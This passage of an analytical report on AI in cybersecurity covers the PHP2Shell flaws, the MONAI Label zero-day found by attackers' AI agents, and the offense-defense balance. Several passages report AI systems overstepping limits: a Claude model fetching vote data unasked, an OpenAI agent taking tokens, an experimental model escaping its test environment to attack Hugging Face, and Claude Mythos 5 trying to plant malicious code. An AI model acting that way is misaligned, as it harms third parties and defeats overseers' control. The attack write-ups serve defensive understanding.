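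### Sites go dark

Officials from the US to Japan told companies to install the patch or consider taking their sites down. Krazit reports that many sites had already gone offline in anticipation of the patches, and PHP Architect's podcast describes governments across Europe pulling servers offline. Greig cites an announcement by Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that manages the country's main roads and waterways. Some services at Wikipedia and the message board 4chan were also unavailable until their operators had installed the patch.

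Greig puts the number of sites taken offline in the hundreds, and Scribner in the dozens. Neither figure looks like a systematic count, and a small shop that took its website down for an afternoon probably wouldn't have made the news. But even several thousand sites would be a tiny share of those that use PHP.

For an owner who could patch within hours, taking a website offline for an afternoon was a sensible precaution. The closure would lose some sales or inconvenience some citizens, but a server that an attacker has controlled for an hour may need a full investigation, because the attacker could have copied its data or left a hidden way back in. The advice was harder to follow for owners whose websites were essential services, or who didn't know when a patch for their version would arrive.

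Customers of large hosting companies often didn't have to do anything, because a host that runs PHP for many customers can repair all of their sites at once. On the evening of 21 October, Stewart (2026) told customers in *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* that their sites were already safe. The owner of a single server has to hear about the flaw and know what to do.

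### Break-ins through firewalls

A week after the patches, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls. The attacks hit targets in four countries and led to a breach of a network linked to the US government. Corvin attributes them to hackers linked to China.

A firewall controls traffic between a private network and the internet, so an attacker who takes one over is well placed to reach everything behind it. OffSeq also lists Palo Alto Networks devices among the confirmed compromises, and these are probably the same firewalls.

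The phrase "70% of websites" can be misleading because PHP also runs inside equipment that people don't usually think of as a website. The owner of such a device usually can't install PHP's patch and has to wait for the manufacturer to include it in an update, the same kind of delay that Willis described for phones and their chips. The owner may not even know that the device contains PHP.

Twenty-four compromised devices is a small number next to millions of attempts. It is also a minimum, because it includes only break-ins that somebody noticed and reported, and a careful intruder could stay undiscovered for months.

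### How many servers are still exposed?

OffSeq estimates that millions of servers remained vulnerable after the patches. More exact figures are hard to get because version numbers, the easiest thing to count from outside, don't reliably show whether a server is vulnerable.

Of the 5.1 million addresses that VirusTotal found on 21 October, at least 758,000, or about 15%, showed a version that PHP's maintainers no longer support. Only 85,000, fewer than 2%, showed one of the latest releases from before the emergency. Greig notes that these figures describe PHP's presence on the internet and don't confirm that any particular system is vulnerable.

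Some suppliers add a security fix to an old version without changing the version number. *PHP2Shell* (sonic0002, 2026) gives the example of a fully patched Ubuntu server that still shows PHP version 8.3.6, although the official fix came in 8.3.36. A scan would count this server as vulnerable. The version number can also make a vulnerable server look patched, for example if somebody has installed the update but has not restarted the web server.

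The official releases covered PHP 8.2 and later. According to OffSeq, code for the fix was also available for 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, but someone still has to build and install it. Researchers at Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems may never be patched. That is far above VirusTotal's 15%, but VirusTotal could count only addresses that revealed their version, and the Talos estimate presumably also includes systems whose owners don't install an available patch.

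A server patched on the afternoon of 21 October was exposed for about one day if attackers needed the leak, or four days if the attempt of 17 October used a working exploit. An unmaintained server on an old version will stay exposed until somebody switches it off.

### The repair was incomplete

Server owners who had patched in October had to patch again after 19 November, when PHP fixed seven more critical flaws that could let attackers run commands on a server. One came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

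Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that the same round of updates was due to fix CVE-2026-115560, a flaw made public on 23 October, two days after the original patches. OffSeq notes that an attack needs an unusual configuration, and the maintainers had scheduled an ordinary fix. Attackers therefore had almost four weeks to study a public flaw with no patch. The maintainers may have been right about the risk, but they had also thought the memory-limit problem could wait.

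On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described yet another flaw that opens the same route into a server. This is unsurprising, because once a flaw becomes famous, many researchers examine the code around it, and most of them now have an AI model to help. But the new flaw shows that 71 days of intense work by people who knew the code well did not produce a complete repair.

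### How far was it a near miss?

The emergency was a near miss for most PHP users, because the flaws could have let attackers take over a very large number of servers and the known harm is tiny by comparison. The potential harm is hard to estimate because the most dangerous attack required PHP to be running inside Apache, and the 70% figure includes sites with other set-ups. But for the owners of the 24 firewalls, and for the network linked to the US government, it was an ordinary successful attack.

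Much of the credit belongs to decisions made months earlier. The Foundation had created a second security team in May and hired developers in July and September. The outside audit found a working attack while there was still time to prepare. Distributors had the patch in advance, large hosts protected their customers on the first day, and many other owners were willing to close their sites for a few hours.

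The known breaches of secrecy came from organisations with a legitimate reason to know about the flaw. Calif had found it, and Chainguard had received the patch so that it could protect its customers. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), OpenAI has since published a five-stage plan for handling flaws found with AI, in which maintainers decide who learns first. That could keep the group smaller, but it would not stop a member from posting a video by mistake, and a flaw in software as common as PHP will always have to be shared with many people. The earlier failure was that the security team could not choose a repair for two years. The Foundation says that a fix stuck on hard trade-offs would now reach its leadership much sooner.

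The leak came at a lucky time. On 20 October the fix existed and needed only packaging, so the maintainers could bring the release forward by a day. If the same video had appeared in early September, there might have been no finished patch, and every owner would have had to choose between staying offline for weeks and staying online and risking an attack. It was also lucky that the exploits circulating on Tuesday evening did not work. GPT-5.6 Sol had helped Calif build a working attack within 12 days of the start of its audit, and anyone who starts from a leaked video or a published fix has much less work to do.

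## Are attackers already using AI to find new flaws?

Attackers have used AI to find a new flaw at least once. In an attack on a university, AI agents found a new flaw in a medical-imaging program and used it to take over a server. Amazon's security researchers could read both the attacker's instructions and the agents' records. Nobody has shown whether the attacker who tried PHP2Shell a month later, on 17 October 2026, had help from AI. It is harder to tell how often attackers use AI to find new flaws, partly because reports of "AI attacks" also cover attacks that needed no new flaw.

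### Faster attacks, known flaws and new flaws

AI can speed up an ordinary attack. A criminal who already knows how to guess passwords or search a hijacked account can have a model write the scripts and keep track of hundreds of victims. In early 2026 Amazon described a Russian-speaking attacker, apparently after money, who used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. Moses, a security chief at Amazon, presents the case as an example of AI letting even unsophisticated attackers work on a large scale. AI can also shorten a single break-in. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attacker who went from first entry to an administrator's powers in that time.

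AI can also help attackers exploit known flaws. The laboratory evidence is strong, since Mythos Preview built exploits from patches and GLM-5.3 used Mozilla's published fixes to compromise Firefox. Evidence from real attacks is thinner. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, investigated an attacker who had the Chinese model DeepSeek choose targets and attack them. According to Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack*, the system did in minutes what would have taken a person hundreds of hours. Most of the machines didn't respond, but DeepSeek found three running vulnerable software versions and tried to exploit them without help, though it failed.

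The same attacker stole data from three Citrix devices and ran commands on 11 systems running Marimo, a programming tool. Unit 42's totals combine automatic and manual attempts, so they don't show that DeepSeek broke into anything. In this case, AI seems to have been most useful for choosing targets.

The third use is finding a flaw that nobody has reported. In May 2026 Google's threat researchers described a zero-day exploit that criminals had probably built with AI and planned to use against many victims at once. Google did not think its model, Gemini, was involved, according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026). The flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, The Next Web reported, so it would not have set off the memory alarms that help AI agents confirm a flaw. The exploit does not prove that AI found the flaw, because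 a person could have found it and used AI only to write the exploit. The MONAI Label attack is better evidence that AI found a flaw, because the agents' records survived.

### The MONAI Label attack

MONAI Label is an open-source program that research teams use to label medical scans and train AI models on them. The attacker probably didn't set out to attack it. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attacker listed East Asian university servers as targets and told the agents to "obtain shell access", the ability to run commands on a machine. The agents chose the methods themselves.

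The agents ran on Cairn, an open-source framework for automated penetration testing. The campaign began on 8 September and lasted about 48 hours. On 10 September Amazon came across the attacker's Cairn server, which was on the open internet without a password. Anyone who found it could read the prompts, settings and a history of what the agents had done.

At one university, the agents spent about 16 hours and 148 steps on a database but never got in. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, adds that they tried Log4Shell, a famous flaw from 2021, without success. They also failed to get into another university server, where they tested more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords over more than six hours.

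The third target ran MONAI Label, which by default lets anyone who can reach it upload images without logging in. Each upload specifies where to store the file, and the program didn't check that this location was inside the intended folder. A stranger could therefore write files anywhere the program had permission to write. The agents mapped the program's functions, found the upload feature and tested it. They were writing files to the server about 11 minutes after they began mapping.

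The agents took longer to gain full control of the server. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that they did so in a separate session, using the same flaw. Whether the flaw would give an attacker full control of another MONAI Label server depends on how the owner has set up that server.

Amazon has high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day, because it found no fix, warning or earlier mention of it. Somebody may still have known of the flaw and kept quiet. But the attacker named the targets and the goal in the prompts, and Amazon concluded that the agents had worked out the rest with little direction. Few other cases have such direct evidence of what the AI contributed.

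The number of victims is less certain. Greig reports that the attacker used the flaw to breach a second university. The Hacker News reports only that the attacker gave the agents a connection into a second university's network, which also ran MONAI Label. Amazon believes the attacker had got into that network the same way but has not confirmed it, so the confirmed damage is one server.

### Who was behind it?

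Amazon links the attacker to China with moderate confidence, which is less certainty than headlines about "Chinese hackers" suggest. The prompts were in Simplified Chinese, the server's clock was set to China Standard Time, and the targets were likely of interest to China. An attacker can fake a language or a time zone, but one who left the control panel open by accident had little reason to plant false clues in it. Amazon did not connect the attack to a known group or establish that a government ordered it.

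Other attackers use Cairn too. According to Greig, Google saw it in break-ins at US aerospace companies, and the security firm Gambit documented a group that used it to attack online retailers for money. These cases don't show that Cairn's agents found new flaws.

### A slow patch and a three-day deadline

Amazon told the maintainers of MONAI Label about the flaw and worked with a government partner to notify the affected organisations. The maintainers added a fix to the public source code on 19 October, but on 21 November the newest version available to install was still from 2024. Attackers therefore had more than a month to study the fix while ordinary users had no fixed version to install.

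On 23 November the US agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies until 26 November to deal with it. Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026) notes that the deadline binds only federal civilian agencies, so it did not directly require universities in East Asia to act. By 26 November, users could upgrade to version 0.8.8, according to Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026). Owners who could not upgrade could block outside access to the server and turn on its login.

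### What the failures show

The agents tried all three uses of AI in this one campaign, guessing passwords, trying a known flaw and finding a new one. Only the new flaw worked. Three targets are too few to estimate a success rate, but the two failures suggest that ordinary precautions still stop this kind of attacker. The agents made more than 30,000 password guesses in a little over six hours, or roughly 80 a minute, which a standard limit on failed logins would stop.

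The agents were sometimes slow. On the database, they averaged one step every six and a half minutes, and its owners had 16 hours to notice them. But on the MONAI Label server, defenders had about 11 minutes before the agents could write files. Greig quotes Moses as warning that an agent this quick can finish before many security teams have examined the first alert.

The attacker also lost little when an attempt failed. A person who spends 16 hours on a database without success has lost two working days and may give up or choose an easier target. An attacker with agents pays only for the computing and can leave them running overnight, so it becomes worthwhile to attack servers that a skilled person wouldn't bother with.

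MONAI Label was an easy target. It had no login by default, its newest release was about two years old, and the flaw was a common one. So the attack doesn't show that criminals' agents can find flaws as subtle as the one in OpenBSD. The greater worry is that the attacker didn't need to know anything about medical imaging, or even choose MONAI Label. Many organisations run obscure programs that nobody has checked closely, and until now the obscurity of those programs gave them some protection.

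### How can investigators tell that AI was involved?

A request from an AI agent may look to the victim just like one from a person or an ordinary script, so investigators usually need evidence from the attacker's side, such as prompts, an AI company's logs or malicious software that contacts a language model. Amazon got its evidence because the attacker was careless. In another case, Amazon's decoy systems recorded requests from agents running on ARTEX, another open-source attack tool, and the requests contained the agents' working notes from real campaigns.

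*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of attacks in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected, grades each case by the strength of the evidence for that use. A case is "confirmed" if the victim, a government, the AI company or the main investigator says AI was involved and has evidence for it. It is "strong" if a security firm only infers AI use, for example from code comments that look machine-written. By 17 November 2026 the list had 289 attacks, of which 146 were confirmed, 110 strong and 33 suspected.

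| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 17 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported attacks | 27 | 80 | 177 |
| AI carried out part of the attack | 0 | 13 | 79 |
| Share | 0% | 16% | 45% |

A general increase in reporting wouldn't produce the rise in the last row. Better tools for attackers probably explain much of it, but investigators have also become more interested in cases where agents do the work, and may be more likely to publish them. Even so, AI ran the attack on its own in only 25 of the 289 cases, while it assisted a person in 197.

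The total is a poor measure of how often attackers use AI to find new flaws. It includes frauds in which criminals faked a manager's voice or face, which require no software flaw. The list also counts published reports, as its compilers stress, and 201 of the 289 cases rest on a single independent publisher. Security companies get attention by finding AI in an attack, so some of these reports may exaggerate its role. But the most careful attackers are also the least likely to appear on the list, because an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private, properly locked server leaves no prompts for Amazon to find and no logs with an AI company.

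### How much of "Black October" involved AI?

In October 2026, security staff began calling the month "Black October" because so many serious incidents became public within a few weeks. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #84*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, attributed the incidents to AI finding flaws and helping hackers exploit them, then made the more modest claim that AI played a significant role in many of the incidents.

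Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, distinguishes between hackers who used AI, human error, and AI agents that acted without authorisation. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) covers further incidents that Reddit users discussed under the same label. The role of AI varied across these incidents.

| Incident | What happened | Role of AI |
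|---|---|---|
| ARTEX attacks | A hacker used AI agents in late September and early October | Attacker's tool |
| PHP2Shell | Researchers found critical flaws, and attackers tried to use them | Researchers' tool; attackers' use not shown |
| AOMEI Backupper | Attackers tampered with a backup program's update servers | None reported |
| GitLab | The company patched a critical flaw | None reported |
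| Node.js | Users discussed newly reported flaws | None reported |
| Georgia election data | A Claude model looked up vote totals unasked | Acted without permission |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | An OpenAI agent took tokens it didn't own | Acted without permission |

Of these seven incidents, only the ARTEX attacks have been shown to involve hackers using AI. Investigators have linked ARTEX to attacks on financial institutions in South Korea and Japan, Greig reports, and the FBI warned about it in November. Lake writes that attackers used AI in several of the month's incidents, so a complete list would include more such attacks. There is therefore good evidence of AI-assisted attacks in that period, but not for everything that people called Black October.

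Some of the incidents weren't from October. Attackers tampered with AOMEI's servers between April and July. The GitLab and Node.js entries concern newly reported flaws, not known attacks. The Reddit discussion also mentioned LiteLLM, a program developers use with AI models, but attackers may target AI software without using AI themselves.

The Georgia case looked less serious as the facts came out. Anthropic first told Axios that its model had got around a paywall, then confirmed to the state that it had not. The model had used a public website and never reached individual voter records. The tokens in the wallet case came from a test network and had little real value. Both cases are worrying failures of control, but neither involved a hacker.

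### Attacks by AI systems under test

Two other incidents in 2026 were more serious, although no criminal was behind them either. In the summer, an experimental OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the enormous record of the attack, but leading commercial models blocked its requests as potentially harmful. It turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model without those restrictions, according to *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge* (Geenens, 2026).

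In July, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an unrelated open-source project. The project's maintainers rejected the code, and the institute reported no real-world harm. Afterwards the institute took tests of this kind offline, and it plans to reconnect them only once its controls are stronger.

These incidents are evidence that AI systems can act against real organisations without a person directing each step, but not of what criminals are doing. Security consultant Joseph Steinberg, quoted by Lake, thinks that developers could easily avoid such incidents by testing only on computers with no internet connection, and that the owners of an AI that hacks should be criminally responsible. Testing offline would prevent escapes of this kind, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who deliberately connects an agent to the internet.

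### How soon after disclosure do attacks begin?

If AI helps attackers find and exploit flaws, attacks should begin sooner. Researchers can measure this for each flaw:

time to exploitation = date of the first known attack − date the flaw became public

A result of three days means defenders had three days' warning, and a negative result means attackers were using the flaw before it was public. The date of the first attack usually comes from a honeypot or a break-in investigation.

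| Flaw | Became public | First known attack | Time to exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citrix Bleed Two | 2025 | before disclosure | negative |
| React2Shell | 3 December 2025 | within hours | less than a day |
| PHP2Shell | 21 October 2026 | 17 October 2026 | −4 days |
| MONAI Label, counted from the public fix | 19 October 2026 | 8–10 September 2026 | about −40 days |
| MONAI Label, counted from the security notice | mid-November 2026 | 8–10 September 2026 | about −10 weeks |

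In these cases, owners who waited for a public warning had almost no time to act. Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of hacking attempts in the first 45 minutes after the PHP announcement, its chief executive said in NPR's *Hacking attempts rise after flaws found in program* (2026). Geenens, an executive at the security company Radware, argues that by July 2026 there was no longer a gap between a flaw's discovery and its use in an attack.

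That is too strong as a general claim. Security companies publish the fast cases because they are striking, so four famous flaws can't show what is typical. Most CVEs have no known attack, so an average time to exploitation leaves them out.

The average time from disclosure to first attack also tends to look too short for recent flaws. Suppose two flaws are disclosed in October 2026, and attackers first use one after two days and the other after 150 days. An average calculated in December includes only the first flaw and comes to two days. By the following April, the same calculation gives 76 days. Comparing recent flaws with older ones, for which the data is more complete, would therefore make attackers appear to be speeding up even if nothing had changed. A fair comparison would count only attacks within the same period after disclosure, say 30 days, for every flaw.

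Missed attacks push the figures in the other direction. On 21 October CISA said it had not yet seen anyone exploit the PHP flaws, and it added them to its catalogue five days later. Amazon's records then showed that the first known attempt was on 17 October, four days before CISA's statement. An earlier attack may still come to light, which would make the interval more negative. If researchers use the date of the first suspicious request, they also count a failed attempt the same as a successful break-in.

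Even the date of disclosure can depend on which event researchers count, as MONAI Label shows. A careful reader could have learned of the flaw from the public code change on 19 October, but most owners could have learned of it only from the notice about a month later. Two researchers could therefore correctly report very different intervals for the same attack.

Attackers may also have reasons to hurry even if they don't use AI themselves. John Hultquist of Google told Help Net Security that extortion reveals an attack to its victims, so criminals benefit most from using a zero-day quickly against many targets. Geenens adds that a secret flaw is worth less if someone else's AI may find and report it next week. Attackers could respond by exploiting the flaws they know about sooner, including those they found by hand.

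An attack that comes soon after a flaw is disclosed, or even before, is poor evidence of AI use. AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days* describes the group behind the 2025 Citrix attacks as advanced, with custom malicious software and access to several undisclosed flaws. Such a group could have attacked before disclosure without AI. The PHP2Shell attempt of 17 October came through a commercial service that hides a user's internet address, which a person can use as easily as an AI agent can.

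## Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

The makers of Firefox fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, and AI found most of them. That autumn, Epoch AI's researchers used a model that anyone can download to break into all six versions of Firefox they tried. AI has made it easier for both sides to search for flaws, so which side it helps more depends largely on what happens after someone finds one.

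### The case for defenders

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* makes the most confident case for defenders. It says attackers have had the advantage because they need only one flaw and can spend months of expert work looking for it, while defenders would have to find every flaw, and no company can pay for that much work on every file. Mozilla therefore tried to make exploits too expensive for anyone without an almost unlimited budget, and never expected to eliminate them.

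A model that easily finds any flaw an expert can find takes away the attacker's advantage, because the defender can now search everywhere. Mozilla found no kind of flaw that people can find but Mythos Preview can't. A top human researcher could also have found every flaw Mozilla saw, so it doubts that future models will uncover entirely new kinds. Mozilla concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all.

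Defenders also know their own code better than attackers do. They have the tests and the people who wrote the program, while someone attacking closed software has to work from a reconstruction of the code. Defenders can search new code for flaws before anyone runs it. A good repair lasts, so an attacker who was relying on that flaw has to find another.

This argument applies better to Firefox than to most software, because Mozilla has paid engineers and most copies of Firefox update themselves. Even so, Mozilla acknowledged in May that it had not found all the old flaws, and Epoch AI's attacks on the newest versions in the autumn relied on one that nobody had reported. ISRG, the non-profit behind the certificate service Let's Encrypt, guessed that motivated projects might remove as many as 95% of their existing flaws by the end of 2026. Nobody can check that figure, because the original number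 of flaws is unknown.

### What defenders have gained so far

Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of them high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. The other 152 fixes in April included 41 flaws that outsiders had reported. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with older methods such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview therefore accounts for nearly three quarters of the month's 423 fixes.

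Mozilla rates a flaw high-severity if ordinary browsing could trigger it and it causes a dangerous kind of memory error. It doesn't build an exploit to test the flaw, but assumes that someone could exploit it with enough effort. Most of the 180 high-severity flaws would give an attacker control of only one sandboxed part of the browser, not the whole computer. Fixing them is still a large gain, because real browser attacks combine several such flaws.

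Mozilla had tried using AI to find security flaws before, with models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, but got too many false alarms. It succeeded once it had agents that could run tests and a system to remove duplicates and track each flaw until the fix shipped. Switching to a stronger model was then easy. The repairs still took a lot of human work. More than 100 people contributed code, far more than most open-source projects have available.

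Some of the most encouraging evidence for defenders comes from attacks that failed. Researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering prototypes, the shared templates that JavaScript objects inherit from. Instead of repairing each case, Mozilla made the prototypes in the browser's most privileged part unchangeable by default, which also protected against flaws of this kind that nobody had found yet. Mozilla's logs show that the model tried this route many times without success.

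Other companies' results are less detailed. Cloudflare's count of 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, does not show how many it has fixed. Claude Security's customers patched 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks, or about 700 a week, while projects that received Anthropic's open-source reports patched about 23 a week between May and November. The comparison is loose because Anthropic did not publish the number of customers.

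AI can also write patches. SC Media reports that suggested patches, along with small test cases, helped Firefox's maintainers trust Claude's findings and fix the flaws. Less is known about how often such patches are wrong. In DARPA's 2025 contest, the AI systems patched 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found. That figure is old for this field, and it doesn't cover the more worrying case of a patch that passes every test but leaves part of the flaw open. PHP's October repair had that problem even though experts had worked on it for ten weeks.

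### The case for attackers

Someone who wants to get into a company needs one usable flaw in any of the programs it runs. The company can repair only the programs it wrote. For the rest, it has to wait for the makers to issue patches and then install them. Because AI makes searching easier, attackers can also examine obscure programs such as MONAI Label, which defenders may not be searching. Mistakes are also less serious for attackers, since a failed exploit usually wastes only computing time, while a bad patch can stop a customer's software from working.

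Defenders briefly had the better tools. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". Mythos Preview ended that advantage the following month. Carlini and colleagues think the same general improvements make a model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities, so developers may not be able to build a model that is good only at patching.

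Yet attackers are known to have exploited few of the flaws that defenders found with AI. The Next Web reports that VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery and confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws in the first half of 2026. Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's report, called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

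That is good evidence against the fear that every AI-discovered flaw leads to an attack. But it is weak evidence about the flaws attackers find with AI, because they don't report those flaws or credit the model. The period also ended before GLM-5.3 came out.

### Attackers first, defenders later

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic think that powerful models will eventually help defenders more, because defenders will use their resources more efficiently and fix flaws before new code ships. In the short term, they write, attackers could have the advantage if AI companies aren't careful about how they release their models. Anthropic gives selected defenders a head start for this reason.

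Anthropic has a commercial interest in the hopeful half of this forecast, but the reasoning is sound. Old software contains decades' worth of flaws, and a better search tool exposes many of them at once. Attackers can use a flaw as soon as they have an exploit, while defenders still have to write, test and distribute a repair. Once the old flaws are fixed, defenders mainly have to check new code, which they can do before an attacker sees it.

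Garfinkel and Dafoe made a more general version of the argument in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), before today's models existed. They argued that in several kinds of conflict, including the search for software flaws, growing investment by both sides first favours the attacker and later the defender. This is because defenders will have missed most of the flaws an attacker finds when both sides search only a little, but will already know about most of them when both search thoroughly.

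### A small model of the balance

The numbers in this model are an illustration, not estimates. Suppose a program has N flaws. An attacker finds each with probability a. A defender finds each with probability d and gets the fix installed in time with probability r. If the two sides search independently, then:

expected number open to attack = N × a × (1 − d × r)

For example, if there are 100 flaws and a = 0.5, d = 0.6 and r = 0.8, the attacker finds 50 of them. The defender closes 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of those in time, leaving 26 that the attacker can use.

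| Situation, with 100 flaws | a | d | r | Open to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides find little | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Both sides search with AI | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 26 |
| Defenders find and fix nearly everything | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4.9 |

In the second row, defenders find six times as many flaws as in the first, and more than the attacker does, yet 14 times as many flaws are open to attack. Even in the third row, users are worse off than in the first. To bring the number of flaws open to attack back to 1.8, defenders would have to find about 98% of the flaws and install about 98% of the fixes in time.

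Finding more flaws can't make up for installing fixes slowly. If defenders found all 50 flaws but got only 80% of the fixes installed in time, 10 flaws would remain open.

An attacker may need only one flaw. With the numbers in the first row, there is an 84% chance that at least one flaw is open to attack, and with those in the third row, the chance is more than 99%. These figures often overstate the attacker's position, because an attacker usually has to combine a flaw in a well-defended program such as Firefox with others. They are more realistic for a program like MONAI Label, where a single flaw was enough.

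The model can also illustrate Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument. Suppose both sides use equally good tools, so a and d are always equal. The table shows how many of the 100 flaws are open to attack as the tools improve.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | 50% of fixes installed in time | 80% in time | 95% in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 18 | 17 | 16 |
| 50% | 38 | 30 | 26 |
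| 80% | 48 | 29 | 19 |
| 100% | 50 | 20 | 5 |

In this model, if owners install 95% of fixes in time, the danger rises and then falls sharply, much as Anthropic expects. At 80%, it falls much less. At 50%, it never falls, because each improvement in the tools helps attackers more than defenders. Defenders start to gain only if owners install more than half of the fixes in time. Anthropic's forecast therefore depends at least as much on the people who install updates as on the AI models.

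### Do flaws run out?

The model assumes a fixed number of flaws. Opus 4.6 found far from all of them in Firefox, since Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many two versions later. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* had predicted that widely used software held a large backlog of flaws that AI could now find, as there was in the early days of fuzzing.

HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* argues that software has always had many flaws, but people lacked the means to see them. This is consistent with Mozilla's claim that the number of flaws is finite. But the more flaws there are, the longer attackers can keep finding ones that defenders have missed.

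The same types of flaw also recur. One Firefox flaw involved a web page table with more than 65,535 rows, the largest value a 16-bit number can hold. The FFmpeg flaw came from the same limit, and fuzzers had missed both for years. Once defenders or attackers know such a pattern, they can have a model look for it everywhere.

A useful test would be to search the same version of a program again with each new model. If a much stronger model finds almost nothing new, the program probably has few flaws left to find. Curl may be close to that point, but most programs haven't been searched even once.

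### Removing a whole kind of flaw

Defenders can sometimes rule out a whole kind of flaw instead of finding each one. Programmers can do this for many memory errors by using a memory-safe language such as Rust, which in ordinary use prevents a program from writing outside its own memory. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, after its programmers began to write most new code in such languages.

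Old code is harder to deal with. Mozilla helped to develop Rust but can't stop all other work to rewrite decades of C++, and Rust prevents only certain kinds of flaws. Code in a memory-safe language can also still contain memory errors. Mythos Preview found one in a program, written in such a language, that runs virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud companies rent out. Code that controls hardware has to handle raw memory somewhere, so these languages let programmers switch off the protection, and the error was in code where it was off. The model couldn't turn the error into a working exploit.

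A mathematical proof can give a stronger guarantee than a test because it can cover every possible input up to a certain size, not just the inputs somebody tried. Writing such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem released proofs that Claude had written in a few weeks for code from 123 open-source libraries.

The researchers began with existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed inputs to one part of a library. For each of 239 tests, they wrote a precise mathematical statement that the finished program will exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude then wrote the proofs, and the core of Rocq, a proof-checking program, checked them. Rocq rejects any proof with a faulty step,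 so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. That is far too long for anyone to read, but trying to prove that a program can't crash also helps find flaws, because the proof fails if the program can crash. Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that some had gone undetected for years. Where Claude had to change the code before the proof would work, the proof protects users only once they have the repaired version.

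A library can still have flaws outside the part that a test covers. The proofs also don't cover programs that do several things at once (multithreading), programs that load shared code while running, or faulty hardware. They apply to versions built for RISC-V, a processor design much less common in ordinary computers than x86. A week later, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 released a proof for a complete x86 program running on Linux. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes it as probably the first of its kind. It covers only one program, but it suggests that such proofs won't stay limited to RISC-V.

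A bigger limitation is that the statement being proved may be too weak. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a checked proof covers only its own description of the program and of what the program should do. An online shop could have a valid proof that it never crashes and still show customers' orders to strangers. To prove that a shop keeps orders private, someone would have to write that rule down, and such rules are typically implicit, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026).

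The description can be wrong as well, so people still have to test it. In a related experiment, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it followed a formal description of Python. The researchers compared the interpreter with the standard version of Python on more than 1.7 million random programs. The two gave matching results on 99.95% of the programs, and the rest involved known edge cases.

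Errors can also hide in the software that a proven program runs on. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a proven compression program and finding a memory error in the system that ran it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, would therefore drop the phrase "formally verified software" and always name the proved properties. Keles is still optimistic about the method, with good reason. If a proof really rules out a kind of flaw, a stronger model won't help an attacker find one.

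### How often do two searchers find the same flaw?

So far we have assumed that one side's chance of finding a flaw doesn't depend on whether the other side finds it. But if the same flaws are easy for everyone to find, the two sides' finds will tend to overlap. That helps defenders, because they are then more likely to fix the flaws that attackers know about. The table uses the earlier example, in which attackers find 50 of 100 flaws, defenders find 60 and owners install 80% of the fixes in time.

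| Overlap between the two searches | Attackers' 50 flaws that defenders also find | Open to attack |
|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 10 | 42 |
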